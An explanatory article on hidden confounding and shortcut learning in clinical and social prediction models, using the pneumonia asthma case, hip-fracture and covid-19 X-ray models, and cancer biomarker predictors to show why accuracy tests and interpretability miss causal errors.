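# Hidden Confounding in Learned Models and the Limits of Interpretability

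## What is hidden confounding, and what can interpretability say about it?

A predictive model takes the recorded features of a case, such as a patient's age and diagnoses, and estimates an outcome, such as death within a month. Developers usually build one by supervised learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the model until its estimates come close to the outcomes in a large set of past records. The model can learn any association in those records, including one produced or distorted by a hidden cause, meaning a factor that nobody recorded. This problem is usually called "hidden confounding". Strictly, a hidden confounder is an unrecorded common cause of an input and the outcome, but writers often use the term for other hidden causes too.

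Hidden confounding matters when people act on a model's estimates. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how courts, hospitals, schools and housing agencies do this. More than 60% of the US population lives in places that use risk assessment tools for decisions about defendants. In the standard medical example, models trained on pneumonia patients learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death, because hospitals had given patients with asthma more intensive care.

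### Predicting an outcome and choosing a treatment

Supervised learning estimates P(Y | X), the probability of outcome Y among people with recorded features X. This probability reflects whatever treatment those people received, where "treatment" means any action that may change the outcome, from a drug to a supervision order. The historical treatment policy is the way an institution treated people while the data accumulated, and P(Y | X) is the observed risk under that policy. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) calls it the risk "under current care".

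Someone deciding on a treatment needs another quantity, P(Y if treated with t | X): the probability of the outcome if people with features X were to receive treatment t. When t means no treatment, this is the untreated risk. Observed risk mixes the outcomes of different treatments, each weighted by how often the institution used it:

P(Y | X) = sum over t of P(T = t | X) × P(Y | X, T = t)

where T is the treatment a person received.

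Suppose a school trains a model to predict which students will drop out. Of the students who failed a course in their first year, 30% would drop out without a mentor and 5% would with one. The school gave mentors to 90% of these students, chosen at random, so 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5% of them dropped out. None of the other students had a mentor, and 10% of them dropped out. The model's data do not include mentoring, and a model that fits the data perfectly will rank the students who failed a course as lower risk than their classmates. If the school then reserves its mentors for students with a high predicted risk, those who failed a course will lose theirs, and their dropout rate will rise to 30%.

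*2-Step Agent* (2026) calls models like the school's "treatment-naive" because their inputs don't include treatment. Liu and colleagues say such models are the common choice in practice. These models don't cause this kind of harm when nobody in the data received the treatment, because observed risk is then the same as untreated risk.

Even a model that has the treatment among its inputs may not predict what would happen if someone were to give that treatment. *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (Schulam and Saria, 2017) distinguishes the outcome among people who happened to receive a treatment from the outcome if someone were to give it. The two are the same if two assumptions hold. The first, called consistency, is that the recorded outcome for a person who received the treatment is the outcome the treatment would produce. The second is that the inputs include every factor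 that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Statistical tests on the records cannot confirm either assumption.

Developers commonly score a predictor by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the school example, ranking students by observed risk gives the best AUC that the recorded features allow, but it is the wrong ranking for deciding who gets a mentor.

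### How misleading associations arise

Causal diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect, help to show where such associations come from. Three arrangements recur.

**Common cause (feature ← cause → outcome).** This is confounding in the strict sense. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business, so they knew every causal relationship in the data. Customers with a greater need for the product are more likely to renew, and the sales staff offer them smaller discounts. The model's inputs included the discount but not the need. It associated larger discounts with fewer renewals, although in the simulation a discount slightly raises the chance of renewal. The pattern does predict renewals, so a finance department can use it to forecast revenue, but a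 sales department that cut discounts because of it would lose customers.

Hidden confounding also appears in a model of cardiovascular risk built from the records of more than 400,000 patients in New Zealand. One of the model's inputs is whether the patient takes blood pressure medication. For one example patient, a woman who smokes, van Geloven and colleagues obtained a five-year risk of 11% with the medication and 8% without it. This doesn't mean that stopping the medication would lower her risk. They think doctors probably prescribed the drug because of earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model omits and which also raised the patients' risk.

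**Unrecorded treatment (feature → treatment → outcome).** A mediator is a variable on the path from a cause to its effect. The school's mentors were mediators, and so was the intensive care in the asthma case, because asthma led to the care and the care led to survival. Intensive care did not cause asthma, so it cannot be a common cause of asthma and survival. The literature still calls it confounding. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) defines a confounding feature as one that influences both the input and the outcome, but then describes the hospitals' treatment policy as a "confounding factor".

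The distinction matters because a feature that shares a common cause with the outcome may have no effect on it, whereas a feature that prompted an unrecorded treatment did change the outcome through that care, and will keep doing so while the care continues. In the case of treatment, the association is misleading only for predicting what happens when the care stops. QRISK3, a score that British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe cholesterol-lowering statins, has this weakness. It does not account for statins that patients began during the follow-up period, so a person may have a low score partly because similar people went on to take the drug.

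**Selection (feature → inclusion in the data ← outcome).** A variable with two arrows pointing into it is a collider. Looking only at cases with a particular value of the collider can create an association between its causes, even if they are otherwise unrelated. van Geloven and colleagues imagine a model of covid-19 infection trained on data from a phone app. Suppose that people who exercise little are more likely to use the app, and so are people with symptoms. An active person who uses it is then more likely than other users to have joined because of symptoms. Among users, exercise is therefore associated with infection, even if it has no effect on infection in the population. Volunteer studies can have a similar problem. UK Biobank, a health study of over 500,000 people, enrolled only 5.5% of those it invited, and its participants were less likely to smoke than people in the country as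 a whole.

### False, unstable and harmful relationships

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, but machine learning researchers seldom use the word that way. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) examined 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 12. More often, researchers called a correlation spurious because it would not generalise to new data (44% of papers), was irrelevant to the task (36%) or was harmful (28%). A learned correlation can have one of these problems without the others.

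A relationship is false in the data if it is an accident of the sample and would not appear in a fresh sample from the same source. A model that relies on such accidents is overfitted. Developers can usually catch this by testing the model on records held back from training.

Other relationships hold in the data but not reliably elsewhere. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, point out that a powerful model can learn to use details such as which machine took an X-ray or whether a laboratory ran a test at the weekend. These details are informative in one hospital, but in another they may be uninformative or indicate the opposite.

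A shortcut is a signal that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful link to the task, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularized the term, applying it to decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. A common example is a classifier that uses the background of a photograph to tell land birds from water birds. This correlation exists in the world, because water birds appear more often in front of water. If a photographer's signature appeared only on the water bird pictures, that correlation would come from how someone collected the images. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats both kinds of correlation as sources of shortcuts. It adds that whether a signal is a shortcut depends on the task, since the background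 is the relevant part for a model meant to sort pictures by habitat. It also notes that some papers say "confounder" when they mean a shortcut, and recommends keeping the two words apart.

Finally, a relationship can be true in the data and harmful in use, meaning that acting on it leads to worse decisions for some people. The asthma pattern is an example. It can be stable, since it would hold in every hospital that treats asthmatic patients the same way. Harm doesn't require a hidden cause either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy only to patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours do die sooner, so the model correctly predicts shorter survival for them and they don't get the treatment. But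 fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withheld it from the people it would have helped.

Conversely, a relationship can be useful for prediction without being causal. The range of the tides and the brightness of the night vary together because the moon drives both, and Bell and Wang observe that a model could predict one from the other fairly well.

### What a model learned and why the pattern exists

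One of the two main ways to find out which relationships a model contains is to build a transparent model, one whose full calculation a person can read. A typical design adds up one curve per feature, so a reader can see how much each age or diagnosis contributes to the predicted risk. Transparency comes in degrees. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) asks whether a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, and separately whether each part has an intuitive meaning. A linear model with thousands of inputs fails the first test, even though its arithmetic is simple.

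The alternative is a post hoc explanation, in which a separate method, applied after training, describes how an opaque model behaves. The explanation may be a heat map over an image, a written justification or a list of how much each feature contributed. SHAP, which Dillon and colleagues applied to their subscription model, produces such a list. A post hoc explanation can be wrong about the model, whereas the curves of a transparent model are the calculation itself.

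Both approaches address what the model has learned, but even a complete reading of the model does not explain why the data contain the pattern. Lipton gives the example of a linear model of flu risk. The weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include signs of old age, infancy or immune deficiency, but it is equally easy to read in both cases.

Misinterpreting a coefficient can affect public policy, even when the coefficient is easy to read. Early in the covid-19 pandemic, a regression on the records of more than 17 million British adults estimated a lower hazard of dying from the disease for current smokers than for non-smokers. The model also included respiratory illnesses, which smoking causes, and van Geloven and colleagues think it probably attributed part of smoking's harm to those illnesses. The study had warned against a causal reading,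 but policy-makers still took smoking to be protective at first, and France almost left smokers out of its shielding measures.

Post hoc explanations have the same limit. In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on small simulated systems with known causes by comparing each feature's SHAP importance with the effect of changing that feature. One feature scored as important even though it was a consequence of the outcome, and changing it would not have affected the outcome. Another feature affected the outcome only through a mediator that was also an input. The model relied on the mediator, so the original cause scored low even though changing it would have had a large effect. A feature's SHAP importance therefore does not establish whether the feature is a cause.

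*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) concludes that explanations built on associations can at best suggest hypotheses, and that stronger claims need evidence about causal structure. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) similarly concludes that seeing clearly how a transparent model makes decisions does not amount to causal understanding.

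Interpretability can still suggest valuable hypotheses. Suppose the school's dropout model is transparent, and a teacher notices that a failed course lowers the predicted risk. The teacher now has a reason to ask why. Mentors may have kept those students in school. Or the failures may have been concentrated in an honours programme, unrecorded in the data, whose courses are hard to pass and whose students seldom leave. Or students who failed and lost heart may have moved to another school before the records were complete, leaving only the persistent ones in the data. If the honours explanation is right, the low risk is genuine and the school can safely direct its help elsewhere, but if the mentoring explanation is right, doing so would quadruple the dropout rate of the students who failed. All three explanations fit the same records, and so the same model. To choose between them, the school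 has to check its mentoring rules, enrolment lists and transfer files, which are outside the model's data, or run a trial that assigns mentors at random.

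## How did pneumonia models learn that asthma protects patients?

The asthma case comes from the Cost-Effective Health Care project, which researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University ran in the 1990s. Pneumonia sent more than 900,000 people a year to American hospitals, and treating the disease cost over $3 billion. Some of those patients would have recovered just as well at home. The researchers wanted a model that could identify these patients using what an emergency department doctor already knows.

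### The project's data and models

The main dataset covered 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Clinical experts chose 46 features that might be related to death, including age, vital signs, blood tests, X-ray findings and chronic diseases such as asthma. About 11% of the patients died in hospital.

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Each model selected a given share of the test patients as likely survivors, and its error rate was the percentage of those patients who had died. When the models selected about 30% of patients, the error rates were below 1.5%. At every share tested, the eight error rates were within one percentage point of each other. The models differed far more in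 size. The neural network had about 600 adjustable numbers, while one version of logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, had only ten.

Another of the eight was a rule learner, which searches for statements of the form "if the patient has these findings, predict survival". Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, give the example of a patient under 23 with enough oxygen in the blood. Labelling a patient low-risk who then dies is a much worse mistake than labelling a survivor high-risk, so they penalised it up to 80 times as heavily when choosing which rules to keep. When the penalty was 30 times as heavy, the rules labelled 35% of the test patients as low-risk, and 1% of those patients had died, the death rate the project's doctors considered acceptable.

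### The asthma rule

The rule learner also produced a rule saying that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Neither of these 1990s papers includes the rule. The account of it comes from Rich Caruana, who helped train the project's models as a graduate student. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that used this pattern to decide who could stay at home might have turned away the people whom hospitals had been treating most urgently.

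Caruana (2017) gives a more cautious account in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The team's doctors, when asked, said the rule was probably a true pattern. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, so hospitals had probably admitted these patients immediately, and "possibly even" to intensive care. People with asthma may also pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner.

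The team had been planning a clinical trial, and the neural networks were the strongest candidates because they were the most accurate. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew of ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment, in which case a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern as well, but the researchers could see the negative weight on asthma and change it. (Some retellings differ. Peek (2018), in *Transparency and interpretability of clinical prediction models*, has the team deploying the rule-based model with the asthma rule left out.)

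It is less clear how much accuracy the team gave up. Caruana and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset, and a gap of about 0.02 on the other. The large gap matches the results in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which studied a separate group of 2,287 patients and predicted severe complications as well as deaths. Logistic regression did unusually badly there. Its AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.77 when the researchers increased the training data from 1,200 patients to 1,601, possibly because of how they selected its variables. The rule learner scored 0.85, not significantly worse than the neural network. Its final rules for these patients did not use asthma, so the asthma rule probably came from the larger hospital dataset, where the gap was only about 0.02.

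### The same pattern in 2015

Caruana and colleagues returned to the hospital dataset two decades later with a transparent model that adds up one curve per feature and a few terms for pairs of features. They used the same 46 features and training-test split. Of the 14,199 patients, 1,542 (10.86%) had died. The new model had an AUC of 0.858, or 0.854 without the pair terms. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.843, and two opaque methods, random forests and boosted trees, had AUCs of 0.846 and 0.849 respectively. The comparison did not include a neural network.

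The model had learned that asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain each lower the risk of death. The 1990s team had not noticed the last two patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspected that patients with either condition had also received earlier or more aggressive care, and recommended further investigation.

The chest pain pattern may need a different explanation. In their 1997 list of variables, Cooper and colleagues call this feature "pleuritic" chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. If the hospitals recorded this kind of pain, the feature describes the current illness and not a history of heart trouble. The pain could still have brought people to hospital sooner, but it would not mean they were already under a doctor's care.

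Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) estimated the size of these effects in the same data in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*. They adjusted for the other recorded features and found odds of death more than 30% lower for patients with chest pain, 20% lower for those with asthma and 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease. The estimates did not depend on the type of model. A 20% reduction in the odds would lower a patient's risk from 11% to 9.0%.

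The overall difference between patients with and without asthma may be smaller than this. One of the 46 features is a count of ten chronic conditions, including asthma, so having asthma also raises a patient's count. In Caruana and colleagues' model, the risk rises slightly as the count goes from zero to three, which would offset part of the apparent benefit of asthma.

### How treatment can reverse the sign

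Intensive care could make asthmatic patients look safe in the same way that mentors did for the school's students. An example with invented numbers shows how many of them would have to receive it. Suppose that 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 20% would die with ordinary hospital care and 6% would die in intensive care. If s is the share of asthmatic patients who go to intensive care, and hospitals choose them at random, their observed risk is:

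6% × s + 20% × (1 − s) = 20% − 14% × s

When 90% of asthma patients go to intensive care, their observed risk of death is 20% − 12.6% = 7.4%. A model without intensive care among its inputs will learn that asthma lowers the risk from 11% to 7.4%, although asthma nearly doubles the risk for patients who receive ordinary care.

The sign reverses when the observed risk for asthmatic patients equals the 11% risk for everyone else. Setting 20% − 14% × s = 11% gives s = 9/14, or about 64%.

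| Share of asthmatic patients in intensive care | Their observed risk of death | What a model learns about asthma |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | Raises risk |
| 50% | 13% | Raises risk |
| 64% | 11% | No effect |
| 80% | 8.8% | Lowers risk |
| 90% | 7.4% | Lowers risk |
| 100% | 6% | Lowers risk |

Two hospitals with identical patients and equally good intensive care could therefore produce models that assign different risks to asthma if one sends half of its asthmatic patients to intensive care and the other sends 90%.

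The reversal also requires a very effective treatment. If intensive care had lowered asthmatic patients' risk only to 12%, their observed risk would have stayed above 11% even if all of them had received it. Asthma would have looked less dangerous than it is, but not protective, and a doctor reading the model would have had less reason to be suspicious.

Acting on the model would remove the protection, as it would with the mentors. If a hospital with the 90% policy moved all its asthmatic patients to ordinary care, their deaths would rise from 74 to 200 per 1,000.

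### What the researchers measured and what they inferred

The association between asthma and survival is well established in these data. It appeared in the rule learner, logistic regression and the 2015 model, and Lengerich and colleagues confirmed it with several types of model.

The explanation that intensive care lowered asthmatic patients' risk of death is an inference. None of the 46 features records intensive care or any other treatment, and the researchers used only findings from the first 48 hours in hospital. Nobody in these studies counted how many asthmatic patients went to intensive care or compared their survival with that of asthmatic patients who did not. The 2015 paper presents the role of intensive care as fact, but Caruana later described it as something the doctors thought possible. The explanation given in an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal is that people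 with asthma sought help early and received high-quality care.

Intensive care is a plausible explanation for the asthma pattern. Lengerich and colleagues found indirect support for this kind of effect in a different database, which did record treatments. Patients with severe kidney dysfunction had a lower risk of death than those with moderate dysfunction, and were much more likely to receive blood-filtering treatment. This shows that treatment can plausibly produce such patterns, but not that it produced the one for asthma.

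The way the hospital data were collected allows at least two other explanations, one of which is selection. If doctors believed that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, they may have admitted asthmatic patients with mild cases while sending home similar patients without asthma. The asthmatic patients in the data would then have been less ill on admission than the others, in ways the 46 features may not fully capture.

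The other possible explanation is incomplete records. The database did not distinguish patients without asthma from patients whose records did not mention it. If staff took shorter histories from patients who arrived close to death, some asthmatic patients who died would appear in the data as non-asthmatic. Asthma would then seem protective even if asthmatic patients died as often as everyone else.

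If intensive care produced the pattern, asthmatic patients really did die less often, and the model estimated their observed risk correctly. But the model was wrong even about the patients in its own data if the pattern came from incomplete records. The 2005 study might have helped to decide between the two explanations, because its researchers recorded intensive care and included patients treated at home, but they did not report results for asthma.

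The claim that the neural networks learned the asthma rule is also an inference. Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the networks had "certainly" learned it, and Caruana wrote in 2017 that the team was "pretty sure". The inference is likely correct, because a flexible model that fits the data well should find a pattern that simpler models found. But neither account describes a test. The researchers could have changed the asthma input for each patient and checked whether the network's prediction changed. This would have shown whether the networks had learned the asthma rule, but it would not have revealed patterns that nobody had thought to look for, which were the team's main concern.

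### A correct estimate of the wrong risk

Lasko and colleagues think most accounts of the case misidentify the error. In their view, the model correctly estimated the observed risk, which was the risk with the usual hospital care, and the mistake was using this estimate to judge how likely a patient was to survive at home.

The 1990s researchers knew about this difference. Ambrosino and colleagues warned that any model trained on these data assumes that patients with a very low death rate in hospital would not die more often at home. Cooper and colleagues stated the same assumption in 1997 and called the lack of outpatients "not ideal methodologically". Lasko and colleagues point out that later writers overlooked this warning. They also criticise the 2015 paper for proposing to change the asthma term by hand when the problem was the failed assumption.

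The two sides largely agree on what went wrong. The statement in the 2015 paper that models "incorrectly learn" that asthma lowers risk suggests an error in the model. But Caruana wrote in 2017 that such a pattern is "not necessarily right or wrong". He argued that an insurer forecasting deaths under current care should use it, while a hospital deciding whom to admit should not. Lasko and colleagues hold a similar view.

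They differ more on what would solve the problem. Suppose the hospitals had recorded intensive care, and the researchers had added it to the model's inputs. Intensive care would no longer be a hidden cause, and in the worked example the model could learn that asthmatic patients have a 20% risk with ordinary hospital care. But the model still could not estimate their risk at home, because none of the patients were treated there. Lasko and colleagues explain this part of the problem better, since recording the missing treatment would have removed the strange pattern without making the model suitable for its purpose.

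Their reading also implies that patterns that look plausible can have the same problem. Suppose that patients with diabetes have a 13% risk of death in hospital, compared with 11% for other patients, but would have a 25% risk at home. The model would show diabetes raising the risk, as doctors expect, so nobody would think to correct it. Yet it would greatly underestimate the danger of sending these patients home, and editing the asthma term would not fix that error.

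However, the researchers could not tell which patients the assumption would fail for just by knowing about it in general. They learned that asthmatic patients might be such a group because they could read the rule. Lasko and colleagues acknowledge this and say the 2015 paper shows the clear value of interpretable models.

The harm the asthma pattern could have done depends on how doctors used the predictions. A pneumonia specialist on the project considered a risk threshold between 1% and 5% reasonable for deciding whom to admit. With a threshold of 1%, a 20% reduction in the odds would lower a patient's predicted risk from 1.2% to 0.96%, just below the threshold. An asthmatic patient with a predicted risk of 9% would still go to hospital. The pattern would therefore have affected mainly asthmatic patients whose predicted risk was otherwise near the threshold. None of the accounts describes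 a patient whom doctors sent home because of it.

There is some evidence that the assumption holds for low-risk patients in general. Cooper and colleagues cite a trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which doctors who saw a model's mortality predictions used fewer hospital resources, with no adverse effect on patients' well-being. But this doesn't show that the assumption holds for asthmatic patients, and doctors in such a trial can overrule the model when they know a patient has asthma. In Cooper and colleagues' own 2005 data, the neural network would have sent home 394 patients, 132 of whom had stayed in hospital. They note that they don't know what would have happened to those 132 at home.

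The most direct way to find out would be to randomly assign patients to hospital or home. The 1997 paper rejects this as unethical because some severely ill patients would go without hospital care. It instead proposes randomly giving some doctors access to the model's predictions and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients.

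## Why do tests of accuracy miss harmful relationships?

The pneumonia researchers tested their models on patients held back from training, and the asthma pattern did not lower the models' scores. It may have raised them slightly. The asthmatic patients in the test set came from the same hospitals and the same two years as those in the training set, and their doctors had treated them in the same way, so predictions that they were low-risk matched the records.

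### Why a held-out test rewards hidden causes

Developers usually make a test set by setting aside a random share of their records before training. This test can expose overfitting, but a hidden cause affects the training and test records alike, so a model that uses the correlations this cause creates will score higher than one that ignores them. Developers who choose the model with the best score will tend to choose one that relies on these correlations.

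Suppose that developers pool 1,000 chest X-rays from each of two hospitals. At the first hospital 300 of the patients have pneumonia, and at the second only 20 do. A model can tell which hospital an image came from but nothing else, and it gives every image from the first hospital the higher risk. When a model has only two possible outputs, its AUC is the average of two shares:

AUC = ½ × sensitivity + ½ × specificity

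Sensitivity is the share of ill patients who get the higher score, here 300/320 or 94%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients who get the lower score, here 980/1,680 or 58%. The AUC is therefore 0.76, although the model has no medical information. Within either hospital, it gives every patient the same score, so its AUC is 0.5.

*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) found the same effect in real pneumonia X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the pooled test images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861. A neural network trained on images from both places scored 0.931 on the same images but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

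Pooling the data did help. At Indiana, networks trained on data from only one of the two places scored 0.725 and 0.756, and the pooled network beat the better of these by 0.06. Its lead on the held-out tests was 0.13, which made the benefit look about twice as large as it was.

### A hip-fracture model and its matched tests

A drop in accuracy at a new hospital suggests that a model relied on something local, but it doesn't identify what. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues looked for the specific signals in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019). They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai Health System, about 3% of which showed a fracture. For each image, they had five facts about the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 about how the hospital handled the case, such as the department, the scanner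 and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

They used a neural network to summarise each image, then trained separate models on the summaries to predict fracture and each of these 19 variables. On held-out patients, the fracture model had an AUC of 0.78, the scanner model 1.00, and the priority mark model 0.79. Most of the 19 variables were associated with fracture. A model that used only the hospital variables predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it.

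These results showed that a fracture model could exploit such signals, but not that this one did. To find out, Badgeley and colleagues built several test sets, each pairing the 207 fracture images from the original test set with a different selection of images without a fracture. They chose these comparison images at random for one set. For the others, they matched them to the fracture cases by age and sex, then by all five patient variables, and finally by the hospital variables as well. In the last set, a fracture was about as likely on one scanner as on another, so recognising the scanner no longer helped, though signs of a broken bone still would have.

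In the 2018 preprint, Badgeley and colleagues also give the number of false alarms in each set:

| Comparison images resemble the fracture cases in | AUC | False alarms among comparison images |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 | 49 of 209 (23%) |
| Age and sex | 0.76 | 68 of 198 (34%) |
| All five patient variables | 0.67 | 95 of 209 (45%) |
| Patient and hospital variables | 0.52 | 128 of 204 (63%) |

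The model flagged about three-quarters of the fracture images in every set, but its response to the comparison images varied. When these came from patients of a similar age who had also fallen and been imaged on the same scanners, the model flagged most of them too. With full matching, its AUC was no better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58).

Doctors' decisions probably connected the scanners to fractures. Matching patients on symptoms as well as age and sex evened out the fracture rates on the two most-used scanners, as one would expect if staff sent patients with different symptoms to different machines. In that case, the choice of scanner reflected what a doctor suspected before the X-ray.

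The team could have built a better fracture detector. They shrank the images to 299 × 299 pixels, had only 572 fracture images for training, and used software to extract the diagnoses from radiologists' notes. A model is more likely to rely on other signals when fractures are barely visible in its images. A stronger model by Gale and colleagues, trained on X-rays from Adelaide in Australia, had an AUC of 0.99 on both randomly chosen and fully matched comparison images. It first cropped each image to the hip joint, which removed the edges where labels and other scanner traces often appear, and it kept a much higher resolution. The Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on, so the test was less demanding. Even so, the result is good evidence that the model detected fractures, and that a matched test can support a model as well as discredit one.

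Whether the reliance does harm depends on how the prediction is used. Badgeley and colleagues see no problem if a model works alone, since a recent fall does make a fracture more likely. But a radiologist who already knows about the fall may treat the model's score as fresh evidence from the image and count the fall twice. The researchers simulated this mistake by combining the image score with the patient variables as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that took the overlap into account and 0.79 for the patient variables alone. Double counting lost some of the image's value in this simulation, which did not involve real radiologists, but adding the score still improved on the patient variables alone.

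### Covid-19 X-rays and shortcuts that travel

Early in the covid-19 pandemic, several teams reported models that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive and negative images from separate collections. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) recreated this design. The negative images were 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital, the NIH Clinical Center, and the positive images were 408 X-rays that other researchers had gathered from scientific publications and websites. Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as the typeface of the letter marking the patient's left or right side, perfectly separated infected from uninfected patients. DeGrave and colleagues call this worst-case confounding.

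Their networks did very well on held-out images from the same two collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The team also trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because all the hospitals were in one region. Those networks also lost performance on the original collections. The Spanish positives and negatives still came from different periods and partly from different hospitals.

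The drop might have occurred because some of the positive X-rays from the Spanish hospitals looked normal. Those hospitals had identified infections with laboratory tests, whereas authors tend to publish X-rays with obvious signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of covid-19. The drop remained, and it also remained when they used simpler models.

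Swapping the side markers between one positive and one negative X-ray raised the network's predicted odds of covid-19 about a million-fold for the negative image and lowered them by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. The experiment used a single pair of images, but it showed directly that a change with no medical meaning could alter the network's prediction.

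The external test could also miss shortcuts that work in more than one place. Suppose that men make up 60% of infected patients and 50% of uninfected patients at two hospitals. A model that recognises only the patient's sex will have an AUC of 0.55 at both, so an external test will show no drop. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in images from new hospitals. The position of the patient's shoulders also differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. They concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the models' performance. They did not measure how much of the remaining performance in Spain came from shared shortcuts. But half of the original performance had already been lost there, so if shared shortcuts contributed at all, signs of disease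 accounted for less than half.

These models probably did little direct harm. DeGrave said it was "safe to assume" that they were rarely or never used clinically, since doctors usually diagnosed covid-19 with a laboratory test (University of Washington's Allen School, 2021). At least one model had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether they used it on patients or only for research.

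Newer networks still lose accuracy when they move between hospitals. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) trained several designs on four large public collections and tested each on the others. Scores were consistently high within a collection and fell significantly outside it. AUPRC, which reflects how many of the patients a model flags are really ill, fell more than AUC did, by as much as 0.411 for models trained on one collection. AUPRC also depends on how common the disease is in the test set, so part of a fall that large may come from differences between the patients rather than a failure of the model.

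### Cancer biomarkers within subgroups

A hidden cause can be another fact about the disease, as well as a scanner or a label. Doctors choose some cancer drugs based on a tumour's biomarkers, which are molecular features such as a gene mutation. Laboratories normally find these with molecular tests, but researchers have trained models to predict them more cheaply from microscope images of the tumour. Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) examined such models in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*. According to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026), their data covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer.

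Biomarkers often occur together. In colorectal cancer, mutations in the gene BRAF are more common in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign that the cells cannot repair certain errors in their DNA. A model can therefore predict BRAF mutations fairly well by detecting MSI. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tumours, 200 have MSI and 100 of those have a BRAF mutation, while only 40 of the other 800 do. A model that detects MSI perfectly and uses nothing else to predict BRAF mutations has a sensitivity of 100/140 and a specificity of 760/860, so its AUC for BRAF is 0.80. It also flags 100 tumours without the mutation and misses 40 with it.

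Splitting the test set by MSI status exposes this model's flaw. Within each group, the model gives every patient the same score, so its AUC is 0.5. This is a stratified test, which scores the model separately at each value of the suspected variable. A matched test instead changes the mix of cases until that variable no longer predicts the outcome.

When Dawood and colleagues divided real patients by related biomarkers, tumour grade or total number of mutations, the models' accuracy often fell. The University of Warwick's press release on the study, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, describes the fall as substantial within groups such as high-grade breast cancers and MSI-positive tumours. A model that confuses MSI with BRAF could cause serious harm, because the two call for different treatments. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models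 May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* quotes the researchers as saying that such a model may have a high overall AUC but "lacks clinical utility".

They also compared the models with a simpler predictor, the grade pathologists already give each tumour for how abnormal its cells look under the microscope. For certain biomarkers, the models' accuracy was just over 80%, while grade alone reached about 75%. A hospital that already records the grade would therefore gain about five percentage points from the model, far less than the model's accuracy suggests. These similar scores don't prove that the models rely on grade, since two methods can reach the same accuracy in different ways. The drop in the models' accuracy among tumours of the same grade is better evidence that they do.

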